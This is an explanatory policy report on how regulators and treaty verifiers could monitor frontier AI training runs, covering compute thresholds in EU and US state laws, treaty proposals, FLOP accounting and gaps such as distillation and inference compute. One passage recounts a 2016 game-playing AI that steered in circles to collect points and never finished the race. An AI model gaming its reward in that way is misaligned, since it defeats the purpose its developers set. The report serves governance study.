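# Monitoring frontier AI training runs when the rules depend on intent

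## Rules about purpose and what a regulator can observe

Companies train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, by running enormous calculations on thousands of specialised chips. Legislators in several jurisdictions have begun to regulate training, and researchers have drafted international agreements that would restrict it further. Many of these rules depend on quantities, such as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Others depend on the purpose of the training, or on how carefully the developer carries it out, and these are harder to enforce because nobody can measure a purpose directly.

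Suppose an agreement forbids any training "intended to raise capabilities above an agreed level", and an inspector visits a company's data centre to check compliance. The company is using one row of machines to improve a model that reads medical scans, and the next row to train a stronger general model, which the agreement forbids. Both rows hold the same chips, so the inspector cannot tell them apart by looking. Even a full copy of the software might leave her unsure what the company intends to do with the resulting model.

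Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that inspectors may know the location of every large data centre and still be unable to easily distinguish training for social benefit from training for criminal misuse, because both need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Even the same code and data can serve either purpose, since a model that finds software flaws can help an engineer repair them or a criminal exploit them.

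Shavit uses nuclear monitoring as a precedent. The same types of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or, if the operator runs them for longer and in a different configuration, bomb material. Since 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has relied on international inspectors to check which of the two a country is making. The comparison is encouraging about the politics of monitoring AI, but less so about measurement. A laboratory can measure the share of uranium-235 in enriched material without knowing what the uranium is for. The nearest equivalents for an AI model are the amount of computation used to train it and its test scores, and neither indicates danger nearly as well.

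Shavit's inspection scheme would give a verifier access to a developer's records. The verifier could then learn the total computation, whether the training text contained code for cyberattacks, what fraction of the training used a particular method, and how the finished model performs on agreed benchmarks. A rule could combine these facts, for instance by capping a model's benchmark score once its training in code generation passes a certain size. Each fact is an observable proxy, which a regulator can measure or inspect in place of the purpose that the rule is about.

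### The stages of training

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights. In pre-training, the developer starts with an untrained model and trains it on a very large dataset until it has learned general patterns of language, images or code. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further on a smaller, narrower dataset, such as examples of good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers usually group fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together as post-training. Inference means running a model to get answers without changing its weights.

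Rules on AI development mostly concern training, but reinforcement learning makes training hard for an inspector to separate from inference, because a model's attempts at tasks during training are themselves inference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for slowing AI development, therefore count these attempts as internal inference, along with a company's own use of coding assistants. Pre-training is simpler to monitor. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concentrated on it but warned that later agreements might also have to cover post-training and inference.

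These schemes typically involve three parties. The developer trains the model, the operator runs the chips, and the verifier checks whether they both comply. One company is often both developer and operator. The verifier may be a national regulator, a treaty inspector or a hired auditor.

### Two meanings of intent

People who discuss these rules use "intent" in two senses. One is the lawmaker's purpose, meaning the harm a rule exists to prevent or the good it exists to secure. For example, the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The legislators cared about capabilities, but they set a compute threshold. The presumption applies to any developer that crosses the threshold, whatever the developer intended.

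The other meaning is the developer's own purpose or knowledge, which some rules make part of the offence. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. The international Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. That wording falls between a state of mind and a physical fact, since a court can infer a device's purpose from how its maker built it.

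*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses similar wording for research. It restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade" its limits on computation. The same clause also covers distributed training methods that would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, apparently so that the restriction does not depend entirely on the developer's purpose. It would cover such a method even if an engineer had devised it only to save on cabling. Elsewhere, the draft stipulates the purpose, stating that AI development that lacks authorisation and exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

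A developer can also know that training will have a result without intending it, in the ordinary sense of wanting it. A company that trains a model to find security flaws so that its customers can fix them may know that the model will also become better at attacking systems, even though the company does not want that result. A ban on training "intended" to raise offensive capability would arguably not cover this company, but a ban on "knowingly" raising it would.

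Two phrases dominate this debate, "unsafe training" and "excessive compute", and they raise these issues in different ways. Training can be unsafe without any bad purpose. Shavit lists negligent companies beside criminals and rival governments as likely violators, and describes competitors under pressure to cut corners on testing. The test is then whether the developer took as much care as it should have, and the field has not settled how much that is. Scher and Thiergart thought that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They found this goal hard even to discuss while the understanding of AI safety was so underdeveloped, and used the size of pre-training runs as a proxy.

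A cap on the total computation used for one model is a physical limit that applies regardless of the developer's purpose. Purpose matters when the cap applies to a kind of work. In a post with the same title as their longer proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider limiting the share of computing capacity that companies devote to "capabilities R&D" to 15%, starting in January 2027. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says such proposals aim to delay when developers produce AIs of a given capability level. No instrument can measure whether a job would bring that date forward, so somebody has to decide which jobs count.

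Dean and Larsen try to avoid relying on motives by defining capabilities compute as any compute with a positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. A company would not be exempt because it sincerely believed it was doing safety research. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, require a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to avoid the label. They note that simply counting everything an AI company does would meet this requirement, but they reject that approach mainly because it would leave no separate allowance for safety research. They settle for a narrower definition that errs on the side of counting harmless work.

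An effect test is easier to defend than a test of motive, but it leaves the inspector with much the same problem. Instead of determining what the researchers wanted, she has to judge what an experiment will contribute to future models, often before anyone knows whether it worked. The rest of this report therefore calls both kinds of requirement intent-defined standards, because whether an activity breaches them depends on what it is for or what its author meant, and not only on what physically happened.

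### Rules, standards and how well they fit

Lawyers have long distinguished rules, which name a specific fact, from standards, which name the goal and leave its application to judgement. The philosopher Frederick Schauer illustrates the difference with "Speed Limit 55" and "drive safely". The speed limit exists to promote safe driving but fits that purpose loosely, since some people drive safely at 60 and 50 may be reckless on an icy road. However, drivers can follow it by checking the speedometer, and police can enforce it with a radar gun. "Drive safely" fits the purpose exactly but leaves people to argue afterwards about whether each driver complied.

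Schauer called a rule over-inclusive when it covers conduct that its purpose does not require it to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that it should cover. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law and AI, applies both terms to H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. If the park authority wants to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If the authority wants to stop loud music, the rule is under-inclusive because people can carry speakers in by hand. Hart himself used the example to illustrate vagueness instead, since a car is plainly a vehicle but a bicycle or a toy car is open to argument. Clearer drafting can fix vagueness, but it cannot fix a rule that is already clear and covers the wrong conduct.

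A cap on training compute stops a very large model that would have been harmless and lets through a small model trained for a dangerous task. Shavit acknowledges the second problem, giving the example of a small vision model for a terrorist's drone. Shavit's scheme excludes such models because policing them would mean monitoring what individuals do on their own computers.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction between rules and standards to AI regulation, calling standards "principles". "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, and a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol is a rule. Rules give developers certainty and are cheaper to enforce than principles, but they adapt less well, go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum,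 and each requirement can sit at a different point on it. It recommends that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers comply, urgently build up expertise, and move toward rules as knowledge improves.

Much of that advice depends on close monitoring. It assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, which is plausible, but it also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. A regulator with those limits who enforces "safe and secure" without seeing the company's records has little evidence beyond the company's own account.

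Real commitments mix the two forms. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed an AI accord with the Trump administration agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to announce, by the same date, a process for internal controls so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but whether an access was unexpected depends on whose expectations are used and when they were formed.

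### When a proxy stops working

The Institute for Law and AI uses "governance misspecification" for a rule that fails to achieve its purpose because it relies on a proxy. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted a program to win a boat-racing video game, but rewarded it for points because they were easier to count than race positions. The program steered its boat in circles to collect points and never finished the course. The Institute argues that legal drafters make the same mistake.

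One of its cases is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". Soon afterwards it became clear that the Soviet Union was planning a Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, which would send a missile onto an orbital path and bring it down on a target before it completed a full circuit. On the Institute's reading, an object is not "in orbit" until it has circled the Earth at least once, so the system complied with the treaty. It also allowed an attack from space that the American early-warning network could not detect in advance. The United States eventually extended that network to track such missiles, and in 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that explicitly named "fractional orbital missiles".

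Better inspection would not have helped in the meantime. Even a perfect tracking system would have shown only that no weapon completed an orbit on any flight, and the treaty would still not have covered the threat.

Export controls on computers failed more gradually. To keep powerful machines from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons, the US government restricted "supercomputers", which it defined by millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit was 195 in 1991. Ordinary computers kept overtaking it, and the government raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three more times in 2000, reaching 85,000. By then buyers could link many cheap, uncontrolled machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could keep that computing power from those countries. The government kept using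 the measure until 2006.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 became obsolete faster, in under six years. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become household appliances and built a royalty scheme around them, with a definition that left out music stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied files from a computer, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device.

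Wording about purpose may not avoid this trouble, as two of the Institute's other cases suggest. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned technology "primarily designed" to break the encryption on copyrighted works. Its drafters had in mind physical "black boxes" with virtually no lawful use. Pirates turned to free software instead, and courts applied the ban to computer code and even to web links, which brought the statute into conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act required intent from the start, and prosecutors still charged people who had merely broken a website's terms of service. Those people had meant to visit the website. The problem was the phrase "without authorization", which, read literally, covered hundreds of millions of Americans. A law on AI training could go wrong in the same way, because a developer almost always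 intends to train its model. A court would need to know which further facts the intention has to cover.

The Institute chose these cases to illustrate failure, and it acknowledges that it made no detailed comparison with rules outside emerging technology. The cases therefore show how proxies can fail, but not how often they do. The Institute proposes stating the purpose in the text, reviewing the rule periodically, and updating it quickly, all of which are sensible and modest remedies. The US Commerce Department updated its October 2022 export controls in about a year, restricting chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with them. A purpose clause can help a court interpret an unclear word, but it gives an inspector nothing more to measure, and the Institute finds little empirical evidence either way on whether such clauses work.

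Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can predict that confidently before training, so they use the number of operations as a proxy. They add that numerical caps avoid disputes over wording, and cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

### Measuring compute and counting errors

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of the kind that fills AI calculations. FLOP measures a total, and FLOP per second measures a speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, notes that an agreement can set its limit in either. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Operators, however, tend to keep records in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. The conversion is simple in principle:

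training FLOP = number of chips × seconds of running × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, which is about 2,800 GPU-hours. With 16-bit numbers the chips run at half the speed, so the same total would take about 5,600 GPU-hours. A verifier who knows only the GPU-hours could therefore misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two, even if nobody is trying to deceive her. Chip models also differ in speed, so analysts often convert a mixed fleet into "H100-equivalents".

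The performance of a detection method can be described by its detection rate, the share of real violations it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of compliant cases it flags. Suppose a verifier examines 200 training runs, 10 of which break the rules. She flags 8 of those 10 and 19 of the 190 compliant runs. Her detection rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 10%, but 19 of her 27 flags, about 70%, are false alarms. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a run would usually reduce the false alarms but miss more violations.

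False alarms and over-inclusiveness are different errors with different remedies. If a verifier mistakes a run of 10^23 operations for one of 10^25, she has raised a false alarm, which a better instrument will correct. If she correctly measures 10^25 operations and the run breaches a cap although the model is harmless, the rule is over-inclusive, and only the lawmaker can fix it.

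## Training compute as a legal threshold

A threshold of 10^25 operations is useful only if the developer and the regulator count operations the same way. No instrument displays the total, so someone has to estimate it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, accept estimates based on the model's design or the hardware.

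### Counting from the model and from the hardware

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token in the training data, the software runs the model forward to make a prediction, then works backward through it to find how each parameter should change. The forward step takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward step takes about four. This gives:

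training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter helps process every token. One of the Commission's examples is a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so putting the full parameter count into the formula would overstate their compute.

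To estimate compute from the hardware, the developer converts GPU-hours into operations using the chips' peak speed and utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. The Commission applies this method to a model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

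Frontier runs are much larger. Suppose a company trains on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly that of an H100), and achieves 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

4 × 10^19 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP per day

This cluster passes 10^25 in about 3 days and 10^26 in about 29. A dense model with one trillion parameters reaches 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens. A verifier with both sets of figures can compare them. If the developer declares that model and token count, but the chips ran at the same utilisation for two months, about half of the computation is unexplained.

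The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a run that used 10.4 × 10^24, which is over the EU threshold. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so a developer that doubles its chips' speed by switching to 8-bit numbers would reach the threshold in about half the time at the same utilisation.

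### What goes into the total

It is hard to decide which computation counts toward a model's total. Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, includes computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The compute measurement was supposed to replace intent as the test, but under this wording it still depends on intent. The European Commission moves the test toward effects by counting, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

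Pre-training and fine-tuning clearly count toward the threshold because they change the model's parameters. If a developer combines the weights of several models, the compute that produced those weights counts too. So does the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text or other material that an AI model produces for training, unless the data is publicly accessible. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

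When counting training compute, the Commission leaves out evaluations and other diagnostic tests, as well as experiments that improve the model only through what researchers learn from them. It also leaves out the larger "teacher" model in distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, and the reward model, which scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

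A verifier would struggle to apply some of these distinctions from chip records. If a company tests its model on 10,000 mathematics problems, the computation doesn't count toward the total unless the company then trains on the answers, in which case it has produced training data and should be counted. The chips do identical work in both cases, and the company may decide months later whether to train on the answers.

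### What each law attaches to the number

One EU statute and three US state laws attach duties to training compute. California was the first of the states to pass one, SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act originally used a different definition, but according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the legislature later replaced it with one that follows California's. The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same compute and revenue figures as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws together as a de facto national standard.

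| Instrument | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | A presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk; notice to the Commission; duties on risk, incidents and cybersecurity | Duties apply from 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million in annual revenue, also a published safety framework | Enacted 29 September 2025 |
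| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Transparency reports; above $500 million in revenue, also published safety protocols | Amendment signed 27 March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million in revenue, also a state disclosure statement, a safety framework and a yearly independent audit | Effective 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
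| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |

The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers.

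The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one. In the EU, passing 10^25 creates a presumption, which the developer may contest. In the three states, 10^26 is part of the definition of a frontier model, which must also be a foundation model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. If a model meets that definition, showing that it is harmless does not exempt the developer.

The EU Act also has a lower tier, for general-purpose models. The European Commission generally places a model in this tier if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A system trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but does not qualify if it can do little else. The Commission also includes unusually versatile models trained with less compute.

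A fast cluster can cross a threshold before the developer has notified the regulator. EU developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. If the company in the worked example waited until it crossed 10^25 and then used the full two weeks, its run would have reached almost 6 × 10^25 by the time the notice arrived. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total before starting the main pre-training run. Recital 112 assumes that they can, since they have to plan and allocate computing resources for a large run in advance.

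California's definition of a "frontier developer" covers a person who has started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the legal threshold. This intent requirement is fairly easy to enforce because a developer who plans to use 10^26 operations will usually have chip reservations and a training schedule. Intent to build something dangerous is harder to prove because there may be no record of it.

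The laws differ on whether a company becomes responsible for another developer's model by modifying it. In the EU, the company may become responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, so fine-tuning another company's frontier model would not normally be enough to qualify. New York's amended law likewise excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

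### The wider range in treaty proposals

The two thresholds that legislators have settled on differ by a factor of ten, but those proposed for international agreements vary far more. *How to Catch a GPU* collects the limits from four proposals published in 2025: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. Some of the proposals limit a cluster's speed as well as the total compute for a run. The last column shows how long the 100,000-chip cluster would take to reach the total compute at which each ban applies.

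| Proposal | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 in post-training | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100 chips | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second | 290 days |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP per second | 290 days |

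Limits on computing speed can matter more than limits on total training compute. A cluster running continuously at Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 FLOP per second would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, it would take about 116 days. The example cluster has a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, so even before any training it would exceed Miotti and colleagues' limit and be exactly at Aguirre's.

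The limits in the proposed bans on total compute differ by a factor of a thousand, and so do the levels at which licensing or monitoring begins. The proposals differ in how much AI development they would permit, but part of the disagreement probably arises because nobody has established how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Writers from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, and Google DeepMind argued in a joint 2025 essay that current understanding of how compute relates to capabilities lacks a robust empirical foundation.

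### Why regulators use compute anyway

The European Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It uses the measure because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

Epoch AI and its co-authors add that companies roughly allocate compute before training, that auditors can examine it afterwards, and that regulators can compare it across companies. They expect the most capable models to keep coming from the companies that spend the most on compute. They think a threshold may only need to identify which models deserve a closer look. Such a rule can tolerate many false alarms, since each leads only to an unnecessary examination. A treaty that bans training above a set amount of compute must be more accurate, because its errors stop useful work or permit dangerous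 work.

The critics mostly object to treating the compute threshold as a measure of risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models in use, reviews the dispute. Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Pistillo and colleagues think thresholds are practical for regulation but also want capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues offer the most technically detailed defence, a framework for defining, measuring and updating the EU threshold, but they limit it to training and leave enforcement at the inference stage as an open problem.

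Ansari concludes that thresholds help find potentially powerful models but cannot govern what happens after training. Epoch AI and its co-authors hold a similar position, so the defenders and some of the critics would accept much the same system. They disagree more about how quickly thresholds are getting worse at finding these models.

### Efficiency gains and the updating of thresholds

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Suppose the compute needed for a certain capability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below the American threshold. Governments can change the threshold, but they first have to decide whether to raise or lower it.

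A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger should fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to catch the most advanced models of the day may have to rise as those models use more compute. The AI Act's threshold is mainly of the second type. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects this level to change over time. A model could therefore lose its special status because competitors had overtaken it, even if it was as capable as before.

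California also targets frontier models. Its legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that were behind the leaders. However, it found that these companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that it might then need to pass further laws. The finding gives the state no power over those models in the meantime.

*How to Catch a GPU* instead treats a threshold as a way to prevent dangerous capabilities, so the limit has to fall as algorithms improve, which makes enforcement harder. The paper judges that outsiders can usually find a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding it, mainly by satellite. A facility with 1,000 is harder to identify because its cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a hotel. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 such chips perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days, so a company could break the ban in Scher and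 colleagues' draft in a building that looks ordinary from above. Lowering the limit covers more of the dangerous models on paper, but it also gives the verifier more places to search.

The laws give different bodies the job of updating their thresholds. Recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the EU figure an "initial threshold" that should change with technology and be supplemented with capability benchmarks. The European Commission can amend the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still lists 10^25.

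California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour compute or a very similar measure. The engrossed Illinois bill gives the state's emergency management agency until 1 January 2029 to make its first report, which may recommend amendments.

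### Compute that the count treats badly

Epoch AI and its co-authors doubt that adjusting the number will be enough, because the training process has changed. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. Developers have since added stages that use computation differently. Their main example is reasoning training, a form of post-training that uses reinforcement learning and other methods to teach a model to work through problems at length.

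OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while its o1-high model, which had undergone reasoning training, scored 77%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. By one estimate, the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published the figure or confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. The higher scores also reflect the additional computation o1-high used on each answer.

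The essay gives a clearer starting point for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 training steps. This stage took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and a fifth as much for reinforcement learning would report 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That total is well below the American threshold, and a regulator could not tell from it that the last sixth of the compute had changed the model so much.

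California and Illinois explicitly include reinforcement learning in the compute total. If reasoning training comes to take up most of a model's compute, as the authors thought it soon could, it will push more models over the threshold. The total counts every operation equally. Regulators could weight some kinds of training more heavily, but they would need to know how much each kind adds to capability, and the essay argues that researchers understand this poorly.

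Omitting distillation is more serious, because the law can then leave out most of the computation behind a model. The essay cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The EU count excludes the compute that trained the teacher. New York's original RAISE Act would have covered any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of its own training compute, but as Cooley notes, the amended law dropped this provision.

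One reason to exclude the teacher's compute is that the teacher may itself be above the threshold and so already regulated. Another is that if one teacher trains twenty students, adding its compute to each would make small models look enormous. But the exclusion leaves a gap, because a company could keep a large teacher for internal use and sell a capable student that was below the threshold. California requires a transparency report when a company deploys a new frontier model, but that requirement would apparently not cover the student.

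The rules are inconsistent about which other supporting work counts toward the compute total. Generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which the essay considers an extreme case. The EU rules include such computation, but the revoked executive order did not. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used AI to create whole training environments, including tasks and scoring criteria, and it is unclear how a FLOP count should handle them. The EU total excludes reward models, even though their quality strongly affects what reinforcement learning can achieve.

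### Compute after training and small models

An operator can make a model more capable without further training by letting it reason for longer, having it attempt a problem many times and selecting the best answer, or connecting it to a web browser or a programming environment. Ansari finds that the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the emerging British code all leave out compute used at inference. As an illustration, he suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might require only 10^24 in a system that makes repeated attempts.

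The figures are hypothetical. A developer pays for training once, but an operator pays for extra inference every time it wants the better answer. This cost limits how many people can use the capability, but it would not stop an attacker who needed only one good answer. A training threshold cannot solve this problem, because the same model may be harmless with a small inference budget and dangerous with a large one. Capability tests can partly address it if evaluators give the model realistic tools and enough computation.

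A compute threshold also misses small but dangerous models, such as the one in Shavit's drone example. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if it is below 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the kinds of input and output. But somebody has to notice the model first, and a highly specialised one may not count as general-purpose. California encourages, but does not require, developers to report serious incidents involving models below its threshold.

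### Other possible triggers

A threshold based on capability would be closest to what legislators care about, and the AI Act already contains one. Under Article 51, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. California considers capability at a later stage, when large frontier developers must set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test against them. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, and they set no compute figure for this requirement.

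Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it is trained. Developers can forecast its scores from those of smaller models, and the European Commission invites them to submit such forecasts when they argue that a model does not belong in the class. A forecast may be good enough to support an exemption, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether a company may start training. A legal threshold based on capability also depends on which tests are used and how hard the evaluators try to bring out the model's best performance.

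Revenue is easy to check, and developers know it in advance. The three state laws use it to reserve their heaviest duties for companies that can afford them. It works reasonably well for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A new laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no customers would be a frontier developer if it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but not a large one, so California would not require it to publish a safety framework. A much smaller laboratory that passed the same threshold would count as large if a large technology company owned it, because the laws add up the revenues of affiliated firms.

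A threshold based on compute spending would cover the well-funded laboratory again. New York's original law applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million in compute. SB 3444, a separate Illinois bill, defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations *or* a compute cost above $100 million. With the chips in the worked example, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million and meets both tests. At $1 an hour, the same run would cost $69 million, so the Illinois bill would still cover it but New York's original definition would not.

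A fixed budget buys more computation as chips improve, so a spending threshold rises in FLOP terms without any action by the legislature. That suits a law aimed at the richest developers, but it makes the threshold worse at catching training runs that reach a fixed level of danger. Accountants can check invoices for rented chips, but a company that owns its data centres has to decide how much of their cost to assign to each run, and it would have a reason to assign less to stay under the threshold.

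A threshold could also depend on a model's distance from the frontier. For example, a law might cover any model that matches the best model of twelve months earlier. No law in force uses a period of months, though the AI Act's comparison with "the most advanced models" is based on a similar idea. A twelve-month rule would keep up with progress without needing a new number each year, but the regulator would need a common scale of capability and a record of when the leading models reached each point on it.

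A trigger stated in months would also release models from regulation as they aged. Under a twelve-month rule, a system that could help someone make a weapon would stop being regulated once the frontier had moved far enough ahead, even though it could still give the same help. Developers would find the rule hard to plan around, because whether it covered their next model would depend partly on what competitors released during training. California's Department of Technology has to favour definitions that developers can apply before they begin, which would be difficult with such a trigger.

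## Reporting duties and what they leave unchecked

Once a model crosses a compute threshold, its developer's legal duties are mostly reporting duties. The developer must describe its safety practices, announce new models and disclose certain accidents, sometimes to the public and sometimes only to a government office. These reports could help a regulator judge what a training run is for, or how carefully the developer is running it, but the developer writes nearly all of them.

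### Before, during and after training

The earliest report is the EU's two-week notice to the European Commission, which may arrive before training begins. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the fuller documents that come later under the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers that sign it can meet the AI Act's duties. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of how it handles risk. When it puts a model on the market, it adds a Model Report with detailed test results. It must report serious incidents throughout the model's life. Regulators can request further documents and now impose fines.

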